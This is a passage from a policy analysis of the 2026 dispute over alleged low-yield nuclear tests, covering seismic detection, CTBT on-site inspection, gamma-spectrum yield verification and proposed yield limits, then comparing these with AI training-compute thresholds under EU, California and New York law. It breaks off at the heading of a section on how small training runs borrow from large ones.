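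Putin did not say how he would respond to an American test that was not full-scale. If the United States announced a supercritical experiment with a yield of a few kilograms, he could treat it as the end of the moratorium or ignore it. His diplomats have warned against withdrawal from the moratorium itself, which a country can announce before it has exploded anything. Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said on 24 February 2026 that an American "withdrawal from its national moratorium would trigger a domino effect", and that Washington would be responsible for the consequences.

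The threatened explosions are therefore larger than the alleged ones. The United States accuses Russia of experiments probably too small for any distant seismometer to detect, and reserves the right to respond with tests of an unstated size. Russia promises to answer a full-scale test with one of its own. A dispute over explosions equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT could lead to explosions of many kilotons, even if no government intended this at the start.

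Both countries can meanwhile prepare to test without breaking the treaty, because its negotiators chose not to forbid preparations. This is a weakness of banning an event rather than limiting the number of weapons. A state would exceed a limit on weapons gradually, so other governments may see a violation coming, but a state that keeps a test site ready complies fully with a test ban until the day it explodes a device. Each state's preparations also give the others a reason to prepare.

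### Diplomacy in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which opened in the spring, offered the signatories a chance to defend the moratorium together. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explained beforehand why this would be difficult. The European Union wanted to express strong regret at Russia's withdrawal of its ratification, and the United States was likely to seek a broad statement of concern about China. The non-aligned states were reluctant to criticise Russia and certain not to criticise China on the basis of American claims. Their working paper condemned "any move" towards a resumption of testing. The phrase was aimed at Washington, and European governments would hesitate to support it.

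The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed text on testing. The last such conference to agree on a final document, in 2010, included five commitments on the CTBT and testing moratoriums. The failure fits the forecast but does not show that testing caused the deadlock. The forecast does show how an unproven accusation can weaken a ban. Each group of states condemns the country it already distrusted, whereas governments that disagree about much else could condemn a single violator if Washington had proof that others accepted.

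China and the United States have discussed the accusation in private. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, places the talks on the margins of multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. American officials pressed China to respond to the charge of low-yield testing at Lop Nur and proposed new monitoring measures. According to a CNN report carried as Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, Chinese officials first raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear facilities. The two sides discussed their weapons laboratories, and one source said the United States would also be open to discussing test sites. The report described the exchanges as informal and preliminary. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did not discuss site visits when they met in September.

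These contacts are modest, but the two countries had not met to discuss nuclear arms control since November 2023. China calls the accusation an outright lie, but it seems to have given Chinese diplomats something to discuss with Washington.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first summit of all three countries' presidents. Their joint statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention nuclear testing. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable for it, according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Their officials could take up testing in that dialogue, but the declaration does not oblige them to. The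 Arms Control Association's account of the summit, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), mentions the quiet American and Chinese meetings about the testing allegations but reports no agreement from them.

### What tests of different sizes are worth

Whether the United States should respond to small tests with its own depends partly on what scientists can learn from such tests. American weapons scientists have studied this several times. The table shows, by yield, what a laboratory with a long record of past tests could learn and what seismometers hundreds of kilometres away would probably record.

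| Yield | What an experienced laboratory could learn | Source of the assessment | What distant seismometers would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.8 kg | At best, that an accident would not set off a weapon | Drell and colleagues | Nothing useful |
| Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading picture of how a boosted weapon performs | Drell and colleagues | A weak signal, or none from the smallest tests |
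| 100 to 200 tons | A partial check on a new boosted design | Cochran and Paine, quoted by UNIDIR | A signal at several stations where coverage is good, but a much weaker one from a cavity |
| 500 tons | How the boost gas ignites, and from that an estimate of full performance | Drell and colleagues | A clear signal, unless a cavity weakens it |
| Above 10 kilotons | Whether the repair of a serious fault has worked | Drell and colleagues | A strong signal, probably even from a cavity |

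Larger tests are more useful and easier to detect, which is the main reason a ban with imperfect monitoring can still work. A country that secretly tests at a yield of a kilogram or two of TNT runs almost no risk of being caught, but it learns little about how a modern weapon performs. A test above ten kilotons could settle important questions, but every government would know about it.

The difficult range lies between about 100 and 500 tons. At these yields, the fusion fuel in a boosted weapon begins to burn, and a tester could use a cavity to make the explosion look like one of 5 to 50 tons. The American claim about China's plans concerns this range. If China has prepared tests of hundreds of tons in cavities, those tests would be worth conducting.

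The assessments in the table apply to the United States. A country with fewer past tests might learn more from an explosion of the same size, or less if it lacked the instruments and computer models to interpret a small one.

### Is the ban a fig leaf?

At the Hudson Institute, Yeaw argued that the treaty is flawed because it cannot catch tests of very low yield, which makes it "basically a fig leaf". The quote comes from *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, which had no reason to make him sound moderate, but the argument is a serious one. If Russia and China secretly conduct small tests and the United States does not, American laboratories are following a rule that their rivals ignore, and the rivals keep whatever they learn. The treaty also protects the violators, who can point to their signatures and to the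 lack of detections by the monitoring network.

This describes the situation well for experiments of a few kilograms. It is wrong about large tests, because the network can detect them, so even a dishonest government has to give them up. Before 1996 the nuclear powers carried out some 2,000 tests. Since then the known worldwide total is a little over ten, none by the five recognised nuclear powers. Even if every American accusation is true, Russia and China have had to keep their tests small or muffle them, and do without the kiloton explosions their designers once relied on.

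Kimball, by contrast, argues that further tests by any major nuclear power would be technically and militarily unnecessary, and that an American test would set off a chain of tests elsewhere. Even if China did test in 2020, he writes, an American test would still be wrong.

The disagreement is clearer with the costs written down. Let p be the probability that a rival is secretly conducting small tests. Let L be the harm to the United States if it abstains while the rival tests, and C the harm to it if the ban collapses and other countries test openly. Even if American tests could make up for all of L, resuming them would be worthwhile only if

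pL > C.

Proof that China tested in 2020 would raise p only to 1, so a return to testing would be justified only if L were larger than C. Most of the public argument has been about p, which outsiders are least able to estimate, but the decision may depend more on L and C.

L is small for experiments of a few kilograms but could be substantial for muffled tests of hundreds of tons. But C includes what the rival would learn from open testing, and a country free to test openly could choose any yield without first digging a cavity. China could learn more from an open explosion of 10 kilotons than from a hidden one of 300 tons, so it would be odd to respond to hidden tests by freeing it to test openly.

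Supporters of testing have two replies. The first is that the United States would gain something from its own tests beyond making up for L. Hegseth claimed this when he said that testing shows whether the arsenal works, but the agency responsible for the warheads does not think it needs explosions to find out. The second is that Russia or China may resume open testing whatever Washington does, in which case C should not be counted against the American decision. The new boreholes at Lop Nur leave that possibility open, but so far both governments say they will keep to the moratorium, and Russia has made its threat to test conditional on an American test.

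Kimball's side, which opposes resuming tests, has the stronger case. Yeaw's side is right that the United States has reason to care about small violations, particularly those with yields of hundreds of tons, but that is a better reason to find better ways to check test sites than to set off an American nuclear explosion.

### Who would gain most

Losey reports that the experts he consulted expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union conducted 715 and China 45. With so few tests to draw on, China would learn proportionately more from each new one. It is also enlarging its arsenal, so it has more use for new designs than a country that mainly maintains old ones. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested even less, and they could gain still more if the end of the ban removed the political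 penalty for testing.

The ranking of which countries gain most from testing changes if everyone keeps to very small yields. In the 1990s, the United States was best placed to learn from experiments with yields of a kilogram or two. Testing on an equal basis at that level would favor the United States, while at hundreds of tons or more it would increasingly favor China. The consequences of an "equal basis" therefore depend heavily on which alleged test the United States decides to match. Once it had tested, it could not make other countries stop at the yield it had chosen.

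Russia's interest in renewed testing is harder to judge. It inherited data from many Soviet tests, so it needs new data less than China does. But it would gain politically if the United States tested first, because it could then resume testing at Novaya Zemlya and blame Washington, as Gatilov has already promised.

### Whether the accusations are eroding the ban

Batool (2026), in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, argues that an allegation can damage the test ban whether or not it is true. She says Washington can use it as leverage to draw China into arms control talks, or to make American testing look like a reasonable response to others. She considers the second use more dangerous and names the signs to watch for: talk of test readiness, new money or building work in Nevada, and descriptions of American restraint as one-sided.

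Events since she wrote partly support both halves of her argument. The quiet talks with China suggest that the accusation worked as leverage, or at least did not prevent contact. Yeaw's fig-leaf remark describes restraint as one-sided in almost the same words she does, and the NNSA planning document is an ambiguous sign of readiness. But she overstates the case when she writes that the CTBTO rejected the American claim. The CTBTO later said that the data were not enough to determine the cause of the signals.

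There is a good deal of evidence that the norm against testing is not eroding. Russia and China deny that they have tested, and neither claims a right to. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has tested openly, most recently in 2017. A government that hides and denies a violation still expects others to hold it to the rule. The Americans do hold others to it. DiNanno accused China of breaking its commitments, and Williams used the CTBT to judge what adversaries may do. The treaty also continues to grow. Robert Floyd told Chernenko that another state was close to ratifying and that he expected the number of signatories to pass 190 soon.

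This objection is persuasive about how governments have behaved so far. If the ban were already failing, one would expect open tests or governments claiming that small tests are lawful, and neither has happened. The objection is less persuasive about what governments have committed themselves to do next. For most of the period since 1996, governments that accused others of cheating were demanding that they stop. Yeaw turned the accusation into a "standard" for American tests. By that reasoning, a state may test because it has alleged a violation, even if it has not proved the allegation and the accused denies it. Any state could then justify its own tests by making an accusation, and Russia has already made counter-accusations about the American programme.

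The long absence of tests is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a moratorium can hold until the day it ends. The moratorium that began in 1958 had lasted almost three years when the Soviet Union renounced it, and Soviet testing resumed the next day. Today's moratoriums have lasted ten times as long and are supported by a treaty with 188 signatories, so ending them would have far more serious consequences for a government. But they depend on the same kind of promise, and in 2026 both Washington and Moscow were planning what to do if it lapsed.

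## Proposals for checking very small tests on site

The smaller a nuclear test is, the closer inspectors have to get to it. Better instruments abroad could expose a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons, but only measurements inside the test tunnel could reveal much about an experiment with a yield of a few grams. Getting closer requires more cooperation from the suspected country and raises the risk that inspectors will learn its secrets.

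### Better detection from a distance

The United States set off a chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, mainly to practise recognising decoupled tests, the kind it accuses China of conducting in 2020. NNSA fired the charge in P Tunnel, in Area 12 of the test site, and added radiotracers, radioactive substances that stand in for the gases from a nuclear explosion. Seismometers and accelerometers recorded ground motion, other sensors picked up low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and samplers collected escaping chemicals and tracers. The agency plans to use the data to check its computer models and refine the software that searches for explosions.

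Such experiments could improve the weakest part of the Lop Nur calculations. Estimates of the yield there run from 5 to 800 tons, largely because nobody knows whether there was a cavity or how much it would have weakened the signal. Engineers who know the size of a charge and of the space around it can measure the weakening directly. But NNSA has published neither figure, and the soft volcanic rock around P Tunnel differs from the granite at Lop Nur.

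Other American projects address different doubts about the Chinese case. Hinderstein (2023), in *Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein*, described preparations in Nevada to compare shallow earthquakes directly with explosions. Seismologists could not tell the two apart from the record at Makanchi. She also described a new xenon sampler that collects more air and processes it faster. To help analysts recognise harmless xenon, the United States had installed monitors on the chimneys of six facilities, most of them abroad, under a programme for producers of medical isotopes.

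These improvements help detect tests of tens or hundreds of tons. But even if the IMS became ten times as sensitive, its limit would fall only from 500 tons to 50, still 50 million times the energy of a gram of TNT. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko that below the network's limit, confidence has to come from the treaty's other tools: voluntary measures, requests for clarification and, if those fail, an inspection.

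### The treaty's own inspections

Only a state that has joined the treaty could request an inspection, and only once the treaty is in force. Under the text published by the CTBTO, a state that suspects another of testing may first ask it for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It must base any inspection request on IMS data, on technical information gathered by its own satellites and instruments in line with international law, or on both. An informant's report would therefore not be enough, although an informant might be the most likely source of information about an experiment in a steel vessel.

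Once a state requests an on-site inspection, the suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself. The treaty organisation's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. The requesting and suspected states may join the debate but cannot vote. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026) recounts that China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The 30-vote threshold is halfway between that and a simple majority of 26. China also opposed giving national intelligence the same standing as data from the International Monitoring System, because few countries have the means to collect such intelligence.

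If the council approves an inspection, the suspected state cannot refuse it. According to CTBTO's *On-site inspection*, the inspectors must reach the state's border within six days of the request, because aftershocks become rarer each day and the radioactive isotopes most useful as evidence soon decay. A team of up to 40 first looks around, listens for aftershocks and samples gases. It reports after 25 days and continues unless 26 council members vote to stop it. The inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. The team needs 26 members' votes to extend the inspection or to drill.

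The inspectors may search no more than 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle 18 kilometres in radius, so somebody must first locate the event fairly well. In the Lop Nur case, the CTBTO published two points 59 kilometres apart. A circle of that size could not have covered both points, or either point and the test site, so the council would have had to choose between the American location and the CTBTO's.

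In the autumn of 2026, the CTBTO rehearsed an on-site inspection in the Namibian desert, scheduled for 10 October to 20 November (CTBTO, 2025). Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* describes a planned search area close to the permitted maximum. The exercise was the third on this scale in the organisation's 30 years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd told Chernenko that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part, including Russians. The organisers had planted evidence but used no nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the governments that had asked for the inspection.

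For a smaller rehearsal in Hungary in 2024, the organisers shipped nearly 100 tonnes of equipment so that 40 trainee inspectors could search 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024). *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes how American and Russian specialists met in the Russian town of Snezhinsk in October 1998 to work through imaginary inspections. Hinderstein recalls that trainee inspectors also came to the Nevada site in 2016 and 2017.

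On-site inspections under the treaty are suited to detecting an explosion of tens or hundreds of tons in rock, which can leave aftershocks, leaking gas and a damaged cavity. An experiment with a yield of a few grams in a sealed vessel leaves none of these. The locations of the tunnels at Lop Nur and Novaya Zemlya are already known, so the difficulty is getting permission to measure what is inside them. The treaty obliges the host to provide access but lets it protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. If the host closes off a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it has complied.

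If inspectors did reach the vessel, their only task under the treaty would be to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and, if possible, who was responsible. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so if they found traces of a one-gram yield, the council would have to decide without a rule whether that counted as one.

### Visits and measurements by invitation

States can open their test sites to one another before the treaty enters into force. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, made the most specific offer. In *The CTBT*, Hruby (2023) told a conference in Vienna that the United States was ready to work out a system in which countries would use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. She wanted observers to be able to attend in person to watch over the containers holding the detectors. NNSA was also considering video of the experiments, perhaps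 live. Arms control groups welcomed the offer in Reaching Critical Will's *Civil society statement to the 13th Article XIV conference*.

The United States had already let visitors see part of its site. Hinderstein describes taking Floyd about 300 metres underground to the "zero room", where the experiments take place. A visit like this builds goodwill and shows what equipment is there, but it does not show whether the experiments stay subcritical.

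Inspectors could learn much more from detectors running during an experiment, though Hruby did not say what these would measure. A simple counter would let inspectors estimate the number of fissions. A detector fast enough to follow the reaction over millionths of a second would also show whether neutrons kept multiplying after the outside neutron source stopped, which would be the most direct check of the zero-yield standard.

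Such invitations cover only the experiments a state chooses to announce. A government could show visitors a lawful experiment and conduct a forbidden one after they left. The United States expected to carry out about three subcritical experiments a year by 2030. Observers could attend all of those, but they would have to rely on the US government's assurance that there were no others.

Rusten recommends that the United States, Russia and China open their test sites to one another, either by agreement or unilaterally. Russia and China turned down the Biden administration's invitation to visit the Nevada test site, though Chinese officials have since raised the idea of reciprocal visits themselves. The offer may have been easier for the United States to make than for Russia and China to accept, because the United States was accusing them of cheating and an exchange would have brought them more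 scrutiny.

### Reading the debris afterwards

Inspectors may be able to work out what happened in an experiment they did not witness. The blast leaves plutonium and fission products on the inside of the steel vessel. These emit gamma rays of characteristic energies, some of which pass through the steel. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues studied whether inspectors could determine the experiment's yield up to a year later by measuring these gamma rays with a detector outside the vessel.

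A gamma detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum, in which each isotope appears as one or more peaks. More fissions make the peaks of fission products larger, but thicker steel makes all the peaks smaller. The physicists therefore divide each fission-product peak by a plutonium peak from the same spectrum. In simplified form, the ratio is

R = A × S × D × (r₀ + B × Y/m).

A and B are known from nuclear data, Y is the yield, and m is the mass of plutonium. S corrects for the steel, which weakens radiation of some energies more than others. D corrects for the decay of the fission product since the experiment, and r₀ represents fission products already in the plutonium before the experiment.

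An inspector would know R but not S, D, r₀ or m. Using many ratios helps because isotopes decay at different rates and steel absorbs some energies more than others. The physicists used a computer to find the pattern in 82 ratios.

The researchers simulated spectra because they had none from real experiments. They combined 1,000 yields, from 0.1 milligrams to a ton of TNT, with 11 waiting times between a month and a year, six thicknesses of steel, ten masses of plutonium, two shapes of plutonium and five measuring times. This gave 6.6 million cases, and they made ten copies of each with different random noise, for a total of 66 million spectra.

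The physicists compared six kinds of machine-learning model. The best one builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested it on simulated cases that were not in its training data. It first classified yields as above or below a limit. When the limit was one kilogram, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time, even if the true yield was only 100 grams away. It also estimated the yield itself, with an average error of 12.4 per cent.

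Nearly all the model's mistakes in the first task occurred at yields close to the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, it would wrongly classify 2 per cent of 13-kilogram experiments as below the limit and 13 per cent of 9-kilogram experiments as above it. A country could avoid most false accusations by staying well below the limit.

The method works best for yields between about 100 grams and a kilogram. In smaller experiments the fission products are hard to detect, and in much larger ones they obscure the plutonium peak. The best time to measure therefore depends on the yield. Inspectors checking a one-gram limit should measure early, before the fission products decay, but for limits of a kilogram or more it helps to wait until they have faded enough for the plutonium peak to be visible.

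These results come from simulations, and De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues do not expect data from real experiments to become readily available. Their models performed poorly on cases outside the range of their training data. The researchers also assumed that every fission product settles in the vessel in the same pattern as the plutonium, but some of the most useful peaks come from caesium and iodine, which vaporise more easily than plutonium and might settle elsewhere.

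Another reason for caution is that yield and plutonium mass appear in the formula above only as Y/m, so doubling both would give the same ratios. The simulated masses varied by a factor of 20, yet the typical error was only 12.4 per cent, so the model must have relied on finer details of the spectra, such as which weak peaks were too faint to detect. It is unknown whether real spectra contain the same details.

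Inspectors would also have to place a detector about 20 centimetres from the right vessel for up to a day. A host could clean the vessel first, bury it or show the inspectors a different one. To prevent this, they would have to put seals on the vessels and keep count of them, which requires far more access than a single visit.

### What a yield can prove

Whether the reaction became supercritical affects the gamma spectrum only through the yield, so inspectors cannot otherwise use the spectrum to distinguish a supercritical reaction from a subcritical one.

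Earlier work by some of the same physicists found that a subcritical experiment cannot have a nuclear yield of more than a few tens of grams of TNT equivalent. A larger yield would therefore show that a test was not subcritical, but a smaller yield would not be enough on its own to show whether it was.

| Yield that inspectors find | Under the zero-yield standard | Under a limit of one gram |
|---|---|---|
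| 0.1 milligrams, typical of a subcritical experiment | Probably lawful, but the yield does not prove it | Lawful |
| Half a gram | Unclear | Lawful |
| 10 grams | Unclear | Forbidden |
| 100 grams | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Inspectors who knew the yield could settle the middle cases if the host also let them verify how many fissions its neutron source had started. A yield of one gram takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ fissions. If the source started at most a billion, each would have had to lead to 140,000 more on average. A subcritical reaction could do this only if each fission caused more than 0.99999 new ones on average. It would also need about a thousandth of a second, far longer than explosives can keep plutonium compressed, so the inspectors could conclude that the experiment had been supercritical.

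A limit on the yield would need only one measurement. Inspectors could therefore check a small numerical limit more easily than the present rule.

### The case for a small limit

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues think that a low limit on yield might be much easier to verify than the zero-yield standard and might do more to preserve the test ban. They suggest a limit of around one gram, 1,800 times lower than the smallest that the five nuclear powers discussed before they settled on zero in 1995 and 1996. They are fairly confident that a country with little knowledge of nuclear weapons could not use an experiment below this limit to design new warheads, but they are less sure about the established nuclear powers. A limit in the milligram range would restrict those powers more but would be harder to check.

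A one-gram limit would not interfere with American subcritical experiments, whose typical yield is 10,000 times smaller. It would also give accusations a definite meaning. If Russia then opened its vessels, inspectors could find out whether it had exceeded the limit.

The physicists point out that states have closed gaps in arms control before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 did not cover explosions for civil engineering, and a second treaty applied the same yield cap to them two years later. After 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme outside its declared facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. In both cases governments made the rules stricter, whereas a yield limit would relax a rule to make it easier to check. These examples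 do not show that governments would agree to that.

### The case against

A limit of one gram would make some supercritical experiments legal, including some useful ones. It would have allowed all the experiments that Los Alamos used to answer its most urgent safety questions in early 1960. The military harm would be small, but the established laboratories would gain most, as they would have from the low limits discussed in the 1990s.

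Campaigners still defend the zero-yield standard. Their joint statement for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), calls universal compliance with that standard essential to the NPT's future. It does not discuss a one-gram limit, but its signatories would probably see one as a retreat from the standard.

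Negotiating a limit would also be risky. Once governments agreed to discuss a number, they would have no obvious reason to stop at one gram, and Russia and France wanted far higher limits in the 1990s. The 188 signatories have accepted a text without a number, and a dispute over a limit could further delay the missing ratifications or give a government an excuse to leave.

As in 1995, a low yield limit would be no easier to verify than zero unless inspectors had access to the vessel. But with full access, they could place fast detectors beside the experiment and directly check compliance with the present zero-yield rule, at least for the experiments they attended. The case for a limit is therefore strongest where a host would allow measurements after an experiment but not during it.

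The United States, Russia and China could make a separate agreement setting the yield at which inspectors report a violation, while the treaty would still forbid every supercritical experiment. If they chose 100 grams, a yield above that level would prove a breach of the existing rule. Some forbidden experiments would go unreported, and a laboratory might come to treat 100 grams as its allowance, but inspectors cannot reach most of those experiments today either. This arrangement seems better than a new legal limit because it would make the ban easier to enforce without reopening the treaty.

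### What the host would give away

A government that has done nothing wrong still has reasons to keep inspectors out. The gamma spectrum of the debris contains information about the government's plutonium, possibly including its isotopic composition and age. The exact yield could help a rival judge the experiment's purpose. Fast neutron measurements would reveal even more because they would show how the reaction rate changed as the plutonium was compressed, which weapons laboratories rarely publish. Directly checking the zero-yield standard thus requires the most sensitive measurement, while checking a yield limit requires a much cruder one.

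Inspectors could check a yield limit without seeing the spectrum by using a sealed instrument that analyses it and shows only whether the yield was above or below the agreed figure. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues note that estimating the actual yield would provide more information than necessary. They also found that the model did almost as well with only the 45 most informative peaks, so the instrument could analyse only those.

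The host might fear that the inspectors had rigged the instrument to secretly store the full spectrum, and the inspectors might fear that the host had altered it to always show a lawful result. Hruby's plan to let observers watch over the detector containers addresses the inspectors' fear. Publishing the software, as the physicists suggest doing with their models and data, would help with both fears because each side could examine it. Both sides would still need a way to confirm that the sealed instrument was running the software they had examined.

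The host could make the results more accurate by telling inspectors about the experiment, but false information would make them less accurate. For small yields, the most helpful detail was the date of the experiment, which would disclose little about a weapon's design and could be checked in part against satellite photographs of activity at the site. The mass of plutonium, which a laboratory would be more reluctant to disclose, helped mainly at higher yields. The host would therefore have to reveal less under a low limit than under a high one, but it would have to let inspectors in sooner because the traces would be fainter.

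## AI training runs below a compute threshold

No treaty caps the training of AI models. Under current laws, a developer that crosses a compute threshold must, for example, test its model, report to a regulator or publish safety plans, and may then continue training. Bans on large training runs have only been proposed. A company that trains a model just below a threshold therefore breaks no rule, unlike a state party to a test ban that conducts a small supercritical experiment. But in both cases valuable work can take place just outside what the rule covers, and for AI that work becomes more valuable every year.

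The thresholds apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

### How developers count the operations

A language model predicts text by means of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer trains it on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The total is therefore roughly

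C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several real models without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it took more, 1.3 × 10²³.

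A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip and U the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. The guidelines assume 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a U of one half. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips.

Deciding which operations count toward a model's total is harder than adding them up. For the most powerful models, the European Commission wants developers to count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added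 to its staff's knowledge. It may also leave out the computation used to generate publicly available artificial data, or to train a "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one.

The estimate may be off by 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the European threshold. Other jurisdictions count compute differently. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but does not mention artificial data, so the same model could have a larger total under European rules than under California's.

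### The lines in law and in proposals

| Rule | Line | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents |
| EU guidelines, for a model that another company modifies | A third of the original model's training compute | The company that made the changes takes on a developer's duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on the model; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
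| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Large companies have similar duties from January 2027 |
| Draft agreement by MIRI's Technical Governance Team | 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run in advance |
| The same draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | The run is forbidden |

Under the EU's AI Act, as amended to July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. They often learn this before training starts, since they plan large runs well ahead. They can argue that a particular model lacks such capabilities, but not that their safeguards have made it harmless.

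The Commission can also place a model in this class when its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces from an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore avoids automatic classification, but the Commission can still add its model to the class. The Commission has to find out about such a model by other means, because the developer has no duty to notify it.

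Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

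California's threshold is ten times higher. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about each model they release.

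New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same compute threshold. The original version also covered a cheaper model if its developer had trained it to reproduce a frontier model's abilities and spent more than $5 million on computing. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law's scope close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

The proposed cap comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training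 that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Without this second cap, a developer could keep improving an existing powerful model with runs below the main cap.

The training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, falls between these thresholds. DeepSeek's technical report on the model, released in December 2024, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion parameters active for each token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first formula. MIRI's draft would have forbidden this run, but the European and Californian thresholds would not have applied to it.

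### Why the same result needs less compute each year

Researchers keep finding better designs for models, better training data and better ways to train. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / rᵗ.

Suppose a developer achieves a result with 10²⁶ FLOP. If r is 3, another developer can match it two years later with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If r is 6, the second developer needs only 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold and less than DeepSeek used for V3.

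*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard texts. It estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (plausible range five to 14 months), which gives an r of 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that r was about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a wide set of newer tests and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work. Sixfold is therefore towards the high end of the estimates but not outlandish.

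| Annual fall in compute needed | Time until a 10²⁶ result needs 10²⁵ | Time until it needs 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

These averages may exaggerate the progress of small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared models retrained with and without particular innovations, and found that much of the measured gain came from changes that help far more at large scale than at small. The main one was the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this finding is right, a developer with a small budget benefits more slowly than the table suggests, and a threshold stays useful for longer. However, the paper's experiments were small, and the estimates it criticises do not cover the other ways a small training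 run can draw on a large one.

### What a small run can borrow

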